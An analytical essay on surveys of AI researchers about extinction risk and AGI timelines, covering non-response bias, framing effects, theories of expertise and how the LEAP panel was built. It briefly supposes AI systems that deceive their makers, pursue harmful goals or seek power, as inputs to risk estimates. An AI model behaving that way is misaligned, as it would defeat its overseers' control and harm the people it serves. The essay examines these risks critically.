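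There are also reasons to expect some carry-over to experts. The college graduates' first answer of 2% was close to the 3% that AI experts gave in the tournament, so expertise did not obviously lead to a different kind of answer. AI researchers' answers also cluster at 5% and 10%, as one would expect if many people use 5% to mean "small, but not zero". One commenter on AI Impacts' summary on the Effective Altruism Forum made this argument and treated the median as an upper bound on what researchers believe. The effect could be much smaller than in the public survey and still matter. If example odds lowered researchers' answers only a hundredfold, 5% would become 1 in 2,000.

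### Who replied

Even with perfect questions, the survey's 15% response rate would leave room for non-response bias. Of those who answered the general extinction question, 47% put the probability at 10% or more. The true share would be 7% if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, and 92% if every one would have given 10% or more. Both extremes are implausible, but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

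Grace and colleagues defend their survey's response rate as normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and implies a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the medical journal *JAMA*'s standard for the surveys it publishes is a rate above 60%. A rate can be normal for large surveys and still leave a lot of room for bias. The critic suggested inviting fewer people and paying each of them $100. The team said it had offered $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had replied.

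The invitation described the topic vaguely, but this did not fully hide it. The e-mails linked to earlier surveys in the series, which had received a lot of press coverage and which many researchers had already taken. People could also see the topic once they opened the questionnaire, and 492 of the 3,270 who opened it left without answering anything, for unknown reasons. If all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share of people giving 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall below 5%.

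To see which groups were under-represented, the team took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and looked up their careers in public sources. It then checked whether those groups held different opinions.

| Group | How well represented | How the group's respondents answered |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% on extinction, the same as academics |
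| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited | Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier and gave a median of 10% on extinction |

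Based on this check, the results are unlikely to be due to too many academics or junior researchers replying. Giving underrepresented groups their proper weight would change little, since most of them answered much like everyone else. More respondents from Asia would, if anything, bring the predicted dates closer and raise the estimates of risk. The clearest sign of a difference by seniority is among people with at least 20 years in their field, 48% of whom gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more.

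But the team could learn only about people's careers from public sources, and non-response bias concerns their opinions. Two industry researchers might have the same number of citations, but one worries about AI and fills in the survey, while the other thinks the topic is silly and deletes the email. The comparison would treat them as identical, so it can't detect the bias. The last column of the table has the same weakness because it describes only the people in each group who replied.

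The best way to test whether respondents differ from non-respondents would be to persuade a random sample of non-respondents to answer. Müller and Bostrom tried this with little success. Grace and colleagues have some indirect evidence that campaigners did not dominate their sample, since only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

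An audience with a strong interest in the subject can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question before it began. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey, and their median was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5%. Self-selection explains only part of the difference. Not all attendees were AI researchers, the answers were ranges instead of typed numbers, the question was worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey.

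### The criticisms in *Scientific American*

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who were invited to take the 2023 survey and have objected to it publicly. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and he objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He thought the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism or what the imagined AI could do, and that such speculation draws attention away from harms AI is already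 causing.

Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. The three direct questions about extinction did not assume HLMI, and their medians were as high or higher, so that assumption can't explain the alarming headlines. His broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem more likely, is harder to dismiss. The mean was higher when the team asked about extinction directly than when "extremely bad" was one of five outcomes, although the formats also differed in other ways.

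Van Erven is right that the scenarios were vague. One of the three extinction questions specified that people would be unable to control advanced AI, but even that question left open how the disaster would happen. Two people who both answered 5% may have had different events in mind. This makes the number harder to interpret, but it doesn't show the number is too high.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the people who did reply would be more junior, and the team checked and found that they were, though senior respondents gave similar answers. She also criticised the choice of venues, which left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Analysing non-respondents can't correct for this, because people who publish only at those conferences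 were never invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a related concern that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

The remaining criticism is about funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the 2023 survey, and from Effective Altruism Funds. Both funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told the magazine that more and more people object to letting it set the agenda for AI.

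Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. On the funding, she said she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that opinions at AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think".

Outsiders can judge the survey more easily than they can judge her even-handedness. The team registered its plans in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so critics could look for errors or omitted results. It also reported findings that don't support the case for alarm, such as the 55% who attributed people's concerns about AI largely to misunderstandings of the research. Funders' interests are more likely to have influenced which subjects the survey covered, and the published data can't show how researchers would have answered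 questions they weren't asked.

### What holds up

The table shows how large the non-response bias could be for the question about five outcomes, under different assumptions about who replied. If researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a certain probability are r times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true odds that a researcher belongs to this group are the odds in the survey divided by r.

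| How likely worried researchers are to reply, relative to others | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
| Equally likely (the survey's figures) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 31% | 17% |

The well-known median of 5% would be lower if worried researchers were only about 1.4 times as likely to reply as others, a smaller difference than the gap in participation between academia and industry. Even if they were three times as likely to reply, which another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum considered implausible for a survey with such a bland invitation, about one researcher in six would still give at least 10%. Non-response is therefore unlikely to explain the finding that many AI researchers don't regard the risk as negligible.

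The problem with small probabilities affects that finding more, since "at least 10%" means little if people use percentages loosely. Answers that don't involve percentages give it some support. In 2023, each of the eleven worrying scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, was rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern by more than 30% of respondents. Respondents were also asked about safety research, and 70% wanted it to have more priority. Half of the respondents saw an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI systems, but this made no significant difference to the answers. Neither question asked for the chance of extinction, but the answers to both suggest that the concern doesn't come only from asking people for a number.

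The dates are much less reliable. 2047 and 2116 are answers to nearly the same question, and neither is a better measure of what researchers think, so quoting 2047 alone leaves out an equally valid answer. Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because the team used the same wording each time. Researchers clearly came to expect HLMI sooner, though the survey can't establish how soon. Among people who named years for fixed probabilities, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, leaving out the most extreme answers, fell by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years.

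## Does expertise in machine learning extend to AI's long-term effects?

The AI Impacts surveys record what AI researchers believe, but can't establish that AI researchers are the right people to ask. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting AI, and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence AI. They add that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly. Few respondents had studied the questions beforehand, and only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive.

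The team had two reasons for asking researchers anyway. Researchers know the technology and have watched its progress closely, so the team considers them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. And in other contexts, the average of many unreliable predictions has turned out fairly accurate. Averaging can cancel out individual errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as a habit of ignoring politics. Grace and colleagues therefore want readers to combine the survey with other evidence, including trends in AI progress, economic models, comparisons with similar past events, experiments on current systems and the judgement of professional forecasters.

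The weight the survey deserves in that mixture depends on how much a machine-learning researcher's knowledge helps with questions such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have studied how far expertise extends, mostly without AI in mind.

### How an outsider can judge an expert

In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts whose claims they can't check directly, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defined an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, well beyond what most people have, and the skill to use it to answer new questions. He also allowed a weaker sense, which requires only a thorough knowledge of the evidence and of what leading researchers think of it. A typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey is an expert in the strong sense on how to train a neural network.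 Nobody can yet show that they are an expert in that sense on the risk of human extinction from AI, and most respondents had probably not read enough about the subject to qualify in the weak sense.

Goldman argues that a layperson can use five kinds of evidence to judge experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, other experts' opinions of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

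Laypeople can learn from experts' arguments even when they can't follow the technical parts. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a quick and polished reply may only show debating skill. A survey that collects probabilities gives outsiders no arguments to judge. They can learn more from credentials, but only about an expert's technical work. A paper at a leading AI conference shows that other researchers approved its methods and results, but those reviewers had no reason to consider the author's views on humanity's future.

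Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI researchers also have interests at stake, but these don't all favour the same answer. Their status and funding grow when people believe AI is powerful, while talk of extinction could bring restrictions on their work. Respondents from industry and academia gave the same median estimate for extinction, so employers' interests probably had no large effect. But Goldman points out that the hardest bias to detect is one that a whole field shares, and comparing two parts of the field can't reveal it.

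Agreement among experts is less informative than it looks. Suppose X and Y are two experts and H is a claim they both believe. By the rules of probability, learning that X believes H should multiply a layperson's odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Learning that Y agrees should multiply the odds again, this time by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

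If Y copies everything X believes, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y's agreement changes nothing. Even if Y copies X imperfectly, the fraction still equals 1 as long as Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose that each expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, and that a layperson starts with even odds. One expert who believes the claim raises the odds to 2 to 1. Ten who reached that belief independently raise them to 1,024 to 1, but if the other nine copied the first, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

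AI researchers' forecasts are only partly independent. The researchers work in thousands of separate teams, but they read many of the same papers and follow the same news. The launch of ChatGPT, for example, probably changed many of their forecasts at once. Answers from 2,778 of them therefore contain much less information than 2,778 independent judgements would.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. One reason to doubt the principle is that a layperson rarely knows how reliable a particular expert is. If careful people have chosen to follow that expert, their choice is some evidence of the expert's reliability, even if they add no thoughts of their own. This could strengthen the evidence from a survey of AI researchers if most of them had chosen well-informed colleagues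 to follow on AI's long-term effects, but the survey didn't ask where their opinions came from.

Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence. Anybody may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't have known whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

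Track records can't directly show who is good at forecasting human extinction. If it happened, nobody would be left to credit those who predicted it, and if people are still here in 2100, that will be very weak evidence that 1% was a better forecast than 10%. Track records can help only through nearer events, such as when AI first manages a particular task, and someone could be good at predicting those without being good at predicting how governments will respond.

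### Contributing to a field and understanding it

In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans considered how to decide whose knowledge should count when a technical question becomes a public one. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to advance a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough only to hold an interesting conversation with those who can advance it. A sociologist may acquire interactional expertise in physics after years among physicists.

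Their main example comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills. Government scientists understood radiation, and local sheep farmers understood how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills. Both groups had contributory expertise, although only the scientists had formal qualifications. The best advice would have combined both groups' knowledge, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from the farmers.

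Collins and Evans conclude that experience with the problem matters more than scientific qualifications. They argue that scientists have "nothing special to offer" on technical decisions outside their own specialism, and should count as ordinary citizens there. By this standard, machine-learning researchers have contributory expertise in what AI systems can do and may soon be able to do, which is one part of the extinction question, but no special standing on whether armies would hand control of weapons to such systems or whether rival governments could agree on limits.

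Even within machine learning, the group with relevant expertise may be small. Collins and Evans use the term "core-set" for the people whose experiments or theories bear directly on a disputed question. If the question is whether advanced AI would pursue harmful goals, the core-set consists of people who study how AI systems acquire goals. A researcher who works on making image recognition faster is outside it, though they may publish at the same conferences.

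People just outside a core-set also tend to be more certain than those inside, because they hear about the research through summaries that leave out the doubts. The survey shows little sign of such certainty about AI's long-term effects. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad results from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which suggests that they didn't think the matter was settled.

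According to Collins and Evans, the manager of a large scientific project can lack contributory expertise in most of the fields involved but still manage well because of experience in a related one. They call this "referred expertise". It explains why the head of an AI company may understand the progress of a hundred teams without being able to do most of their work. But it applies to managing research, and much less to judging how societies respond to what the research produces.

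Collins and Evans also suggest that when two groups need to combine their knowledge, only one needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that group can then take responsibility for combining it. AIDS activists in San Francisco, who were outsiders to medical research, learned its language and then gained a say in how researchers ran clinical trials. For AI, this could mean political scientists learning enough machine learning to question engineers, or the reverse. The AI Impacts survey leaves each respondent to combine the fields alone, however little they know about the others.

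### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years trying to settle their differences over expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had documented errors of intuition for much of his career, and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were remarkably good. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they named two conditions that must hold before an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

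Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because the early signs are real and the nurses have seen many sick babies. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

A machine-learning researcher predicting whether a change in training will improve a system is in much the same position as the nurse. Experiments give clear results, often soon, and a researcher sees a great many of them over a career. The same researcher has no such feedback when predicting whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, because no one has ever observed a case and the outcome will come too late to improve anyone's judgment.

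Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, are good at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals often don't notice where their skill ends, because a baseless intuition feels the same as a sound one. A researcher's confidence that AI will or won't cause human extinction therefore gives other people little reason to agree.

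Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a researcher can instead reason about extinction step by step. But this reasoning would have less support than an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge of a new design. The engineer doesn't need to have seen similar bridges fail, because the calculation relies on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of how societies and very capable machines will affect each other. Most respondents probably didn't work through any such theory, given how much their dates depended on the form of the question.

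Replacing the expert with a formula wouldn't help either, because the formula would need records of similar cases, and none exist for extinction by AI. Formulas do often beat people when the clues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professionals. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies and the professional in 8, with no difference in 65.

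The best-known evidence on long-range forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* says he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years, and asked them about matters inside and outside their fields. Jason Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, that each question offered three possible outcomes and the experts divided ten points among them. The outcomes might be a country's economy growing by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts about 28,000 forecasts and WNYC more than 82,000, probably because WNYC counted each of the three probabilities separately.

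Kahneman and Klein report that experts' forecasts of long-term political events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, some people forecast no better than chance. Jason Collins adds in his review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, that even a simple rule that assumes recent trends will continue did better than the experts. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than the hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything.

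Kahneman and Klein think Tetlock's experts failed because the task is impossible. They point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been born a girl, and that the twentieth century would then have been very different in ways no one can specify. The chance of extinction by 2100 depends on more than 70 years of political events, so estimating it is at least as hard as the task Tetlock's experts faced.

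Tetlock's result has two limits. Collins mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Tetlock was too hard on experts, and a test made up of open questions does leave out what experts have already settled. More important here, Tetlock tested forecasts of politics and economics. Some technical trends are much steadier than elections, so his study doesn't show that researchers can't predict what AI systems will be able to do in three years.

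### Dividing the question among disciplines

An estimate of the probability of extinction combines several separate judgements. Suppose extinction comes from an AI system that people lose control of. For that to happen by 2100, the system must become capable of causing extinction and have goals that lead to it, people must give it enough access and power, governments must fail to stop it, and the survivors of any disaster must fail to recover. The table matches each judgement with the people who probably know most about it. The last column applies Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback.

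| Judgement | What one has to estimate | Who knows most about it | Feedback they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether AI becomes able to kill or overpower everyone | Machine-learning researchers, with specialists in chips, weapons and biology | Quick for the next system, none for systems far beyond people |
| Motives | Whether such a system would have goals that conflict with human survival | Researchers who study how AI systems acquire goals | Tests on current systems, which may not apply to later ones |
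| Deployment | Whether companies and armies would give it enough access and power | Economists, military analysts, computer-security specialists and sociologists who study organisations | Some, from earlier technologies |
| Politics | Whether governments would fail to prevent or stop it | Political scientists and historians of arms control | Slow and hard to interpret |
| Recovery | Whether the survivors would fail to rebuild | Specialists in epidemics and food supply, and historians of disasters | Only from smaller disasters |

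Machine-learning researchers are the main experts on AI systems' capabilities, and some of them are the main experts on the systems' motives. As a group, however, they disagree about motives. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance, and opinions on it varied widely. On a separate question, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. If they are right, it will be hard to check such systems' motives.

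The other three judgements matter a great deal to the result. If one multiplies five invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the calculation for a middling forecaster might be

80% × 30% × 50% × 40% × 25% = 1.2%.

An optimist about human institutions could accept the first two numbers and halve the other three, which gives 0.15%. A pessimist could also accept the first two but put the others at 90%, 80% and 50%, which gives 8.6%. The pessimist's estimate is almost 60 times the optimist's, even though they agree about everything in machine learning. Disagreement about machine learning can matter as much. If two forecasters agree on everything except motives, and one puts that number at 2% and the other at 80%, their estimates will differ by a factor of 40.

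Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a low number, especially if people forget that the steps are connected (a system clever enough to deceive its makers is also more likely to obtain access). The chain also covers only one route. People could use AI to engineer a virus without any AI system having dangerous goals, and the experts on their motives would be scholars of terrorism. The method can't settle the answer, but it does show how much the answer depends on knowledge from outside machine learning.

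Even the question of when very capable AI will arrive, which is closest to machine learning, needs several disciplines. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *AI Timelines* lists the questions that his organisation, Open Philanthropy, investigated to estimate the date. Comparing AI models with human and animal brains takes neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Estimating a date only from the years and money already spent on AI takes probability theory. Whether the world economy could start growing by more than 30% a year is a question for economists and economic historians, and how far earlier predictions about AI were hype is a question for historians.

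### Who should answer instead

One argument for still putting machine-learning researchers first is that other experts depend on them to know what AI can do. A political scientist who misunderstands this will draw conclusions about the wrong technology, however well they reason. Karnofsky replies that relying only on people who build AI is like relying on solar-energy researchers or oil companies to forecast climate change. They know some of what matters, but building a technology is a different activity from forecasting its effects. This is a strong argument against asking only researchers, but it gives little reason to leave them out, because a climate forecaster does need to know how fast solar panels are getting cheaper.

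AI researchers' record of forecasting progress in their own field is also mixed. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that in 2022 respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs by about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. The reviewer adds that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

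Another view is that the claim that AI will cause extinction is mainly about the long-term future, with AI only as the means. Anyone who believes it must reject other pictures of the coming century, such as ordinary economic growth or a century in which nuclear war is the main danger. Historians, economists and philosophers who have compared such pictures would then have a better claim to be the experts. But they get no more feedback about the year 2100 than AI researchers do, and the experts Tetlock studied included people who had studied politics for a living. The best reply is that they can be useful without being good at prediction. They can be experts in Goldman's weak sense, meaning that they know the arguments and can notice when someone leaves out a step. For example, a researcher might go straight from "AI will be very capable" to "people will lose control".

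If prediction is what matters, the experts may be people who have proved good at it. Karnofsky compares forecasting AI to predicting who will win an election, which academic political scientists don't usually do, or to trading shares, which is not what academic economists do. But forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, and their skill may not carry over to unprecedented events. 80,000 Hours makes this criticism too, and adds that superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had already been wrong about the growth of the computing power used to train AI. Defenders of forecasters can answer that every other group also lacks long-range feedback, and that forecasters can learn about AI more easily than most AI researchers can acquire a forecasting record. Forecasters who did this learning would have what Collins and Evans call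 interactional expertise.

Karnofsky thinks that no one is an expert on this question yet. He argues that no job or degree qualifies someone to say when AI will transform the world, and that no large institution is devoted to finding out. He still gave his own estimates, including about a 50% chance by 2060 of AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He says that no expert consensus contradicts or supports them.

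A sceptic might say that in this case people should wait. The discussion takes place among a small group of similar people who mostly talk to each other, and they may be flattering themselves that they live at a turning point in history. Perhaps the rest of the world should pay attention once hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached the kind of agreement that exists on climate change. Karnofsky accepts the description of the group but gives three reasons not to wait:

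- AI may arrive before a mature field does. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science didn't exist, it would be a mistake to spend decades building the science before cutting emissions.
- Taking a claim seriously is a good way to find out what is wrong with it, because critics rarely bother with ideas that nobody believes. Open Philanthropy wrote detailed reports partly so that outside specialists would have something definite to attack.
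- Someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on a new problem, however serious it is.

These are good reasons to investigate and to take precautions, but they don't make anyone's estimate more accurate. The second reason also holds only if the critics come from outside the group. Otherwise Goldman's problem applies, and agreement among people who learned the arguments from one another is weak evidence. Karnofsky discloses in the essay that Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive, paid for most of the research he cites and for many of its reviews.

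80,000 Hours takes the less drastic position that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". It compares five groups by when each expected a 25% chance of AGI, but the groups were not all forecasting the same thing. The company leaders had no clear definition, and the published researchers were forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The other three groups used a four-part test from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The test includes skill at handling physical objects with a robot.

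| Group | 25% chance by | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | See the next systems first; most accurate about recent progress | Gain from hype; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology; a broader group | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | 2029 | Good record on near-term events | Seem unusually interested in AI |
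| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | About 2047 | Good record on near-term events | Know less about AI; answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters, 2023 | About 2029 | Excellent record; know more about AI | Probably joined the subject because they thought it important |

The reviewer gives some weight to every group. This makes sense if their errors are unrelated, and some are, because company leaders have a motive to exaggerate and superforecasters don't. But no group has a record of forecasting anything as distant or as new as the effects of AGI, and averaging their forecasts can't correct a weakness they all share. The table also covers only the date. Forecasting extinction would also require knowledge of deployment, politics and recovery, and none of the five groups consists of people who study those.

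80,000 Hours argues that disagreement among experts doesn't justify doing nothing. If 30% of experts said your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, the lack of consensus would not persuade you to board. The comparison is persuasive largely because aircraft engineers have examined many crashes and know what causes them, while nobody has examined an extinction caused by AI. A defender could answer that passengers would hesitate even if the warning came from people with no special knowledge of aircraft, as long as those people had thought about it and had no reason to lie. That is probably true, but then it is the size of the possible loss that justifies caution, and the warning only needs to be credible enough that a passenger can't dismiss it.

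## Who is chosen as an expert when there is no qualification?

Anyone can check whether a person is a doctor by looking them up in a register. Doctors study much the same syllabus, pass exams and need a licence to practise. Actuaries, who work out how much money an insurer or pension fund must hold to meet future claims, also pass years of professional exams, and in many countries only a qualified actuary may sign some of those calculations. Both can lose the right to practise if they are incompetent or dishonest, and the people they harm can sue them.

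A medical licence guarantees that doctors share a minimum of knowledge and gives them a reason to be careful. It doesn't make them right about unsettled questions, and licensed doctors often disagree about new treatments. Licensing also settles who counts as an expert, so a pollster who wants to know what heart surgeons think can start from a complete, undisputed list of them.

Actuaries are the closer comparison for AI, because they estimate the chances of future events for a living. Their examiners can mark the answers because many people die, crash cars and make claims every year, and the records show which methods work. An examiner in the effects of AGI could test whether candidates know how developers train AI systems, understand probability and can set out the main arguments for and against expecting a catastrophe. But nobody could mark their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.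 No such examination exists, no law reserves the subject for licence holders, and a forecaster who is badly wrong about AGI has only their reputation to lose. Researchers and governments who want expert opinion therefore have to make their own rules for whom to ask.

### Papers, citations, jobs and fame

AI Impacts invites everyone who published a paper the previous year at any of six leading venues. This rule is easy to apply, and the survey team can't favour people it agrees with. But it gives a student who was one of a dozen co-authors of a single paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it excludes company researchers whose employers keep their results secret.

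Citation counts, which measure how often other papers refer to someone's work, help identify people whose research has mattered to their colleagues. Müller and Bostrom used them for their list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Selecting by citations favours older researchers, because citations take years to accumulate, and people in large fields that publish quickly. In one recent panel the computer scientists had a median of 7,100 citations and the economists 2,200. The economists were probably no less distinguished in their own field, but a single threshold would be harder for them to meet.

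Other rules rely on a person's job. Employees of AI companies often see new systems months before anyone else, but their pay may depend on the public's view of AI. Staff at policy institutes may study AI's effects on society full-time, which few machine-learning researchers do. But an institute's founders and funders often have a point of view and may hire people who share it.

Researchers can also use a list that someone else has compiled. TIME magazine publishes a yearly list of the 100 most influential people in AI, but influential people aren't necessarily knowledgeable about the technology. The 2024 list included the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had objected to a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers. Her complaint affected how people think about AI and consent, but it doesn't make her an expert on when AGI will arrive. Researchers can also ask experts to recommend colleagues. Experts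 may know of able people who publish little, but they also tend to name friends and people who think as they do.

### How LEAP built its panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, combines most of these rules. It targets the prominent experts whom policymakers and other leaders "would be most inclined to consult" about AI's progress and impact (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

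LEAP's selection method avoids having to decide who understands AI's future. It suits a project meant to inform governments, because it shows what a minister would hear after asking a few hundred well-regarded people instead of two or three. The panel will also reflect policymakers' mistakes about whom to trust. If ministers overrate famous professors, the panel will include too many of those professors.

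The team looked for experts in four groups. It began with a sampling frame of 1,773 people and expanded it to 4,013 because too few had joined. The participants in the table completed at least one survey, and the last column divides their number by the size of the full frame.

| Group | Where the team looked | Full frame | Participants | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Top-cited authors in each age group; authors of the top-rated papers at leading AI conferences | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
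| Economists | Top-cited authors on AI and technology; members of a US panel of economic experts; people at economics conferences on AI | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading AI models; employees of AI companies that have raised a lot of money | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy staff | Researchers at institutions that lead the debate on AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

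The true response rates may be a little higher, because the full frame may include people who never received an invitation. Industry staff make up 41% of the frame but, by the team's own figure, 36% of those invited. The rate is still well below the 15% of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but LEAP takes much more work, with monthly surveys that each took the median expert 44 minutes. The superforecasters, who are used to this kind of work, were far more willing to take part, and 60 of the 67 invited did.

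Industry staff were less than half as likely to take part as any other group, so the panel underrepresents the people who know most about unreleased systems. Industry staff may be busier, or their employers may not want them to publish forecasts about their own products.

The table lists 280 participants in total, but the paper's abstract gives 339. A later breakdown also adds up to 339, with 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The team reassigned people to groups according to their current jobs, but this can't have added 59 people to the total. The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out people who joined on a participant's recommendation. If so, about a third of the 172 people invited this way joined, a far higher rate than in any of the four groups, and they made up about one in six panellists.

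To join by referral, a person had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- They met the requirements of one of the team's other sources.
- They had more than 1,000 academic citations.
- They were a PhD student or postgraduate researcher with more than 300 citations.

These conditions ruled out only seven of the recommended people who enrolled. The rest averaged 11.6 years of experience, compared with 12 for respondents to the first survey. So the referrals don't seem to have filled the panel with beginners, but years of experience can't show whether people recommended others who agreed with them.

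### Deciding how much each expert counts

Murphy and colleagues compared the respondents with the initial frame. Most differences were small, but two were large. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the frame and 28% of respondents, while employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of the frame and 8% of respondents.

The team corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking weights respondents so that the group matches the frame on one characteristic, then adjusts the weights to match the next, and repeats the cycle until the group roughly matches on all of them. If effective altruism were the only characteristic, each person with ties to it would count half as much as before (14 ÷ 28), and everyone else about 1.2 times as much (86 ÷ 72). If working at a top company were the only one, each employee of those companies would count 2.25 times as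 much (18 ÷ 8). Because the team also adjusted for age, experience, gender, continent, education and type of expertise, the final shares, 12% for effective altruism and 16% for the top companies, don't match the frame exactly.

The weights made no substantial difference to LEAP's results, which suggests that the surplus of effective altruists did not determine the panel's forecasts. But as with the AI Impacts survey, weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between people who replied and similar people who didn't.

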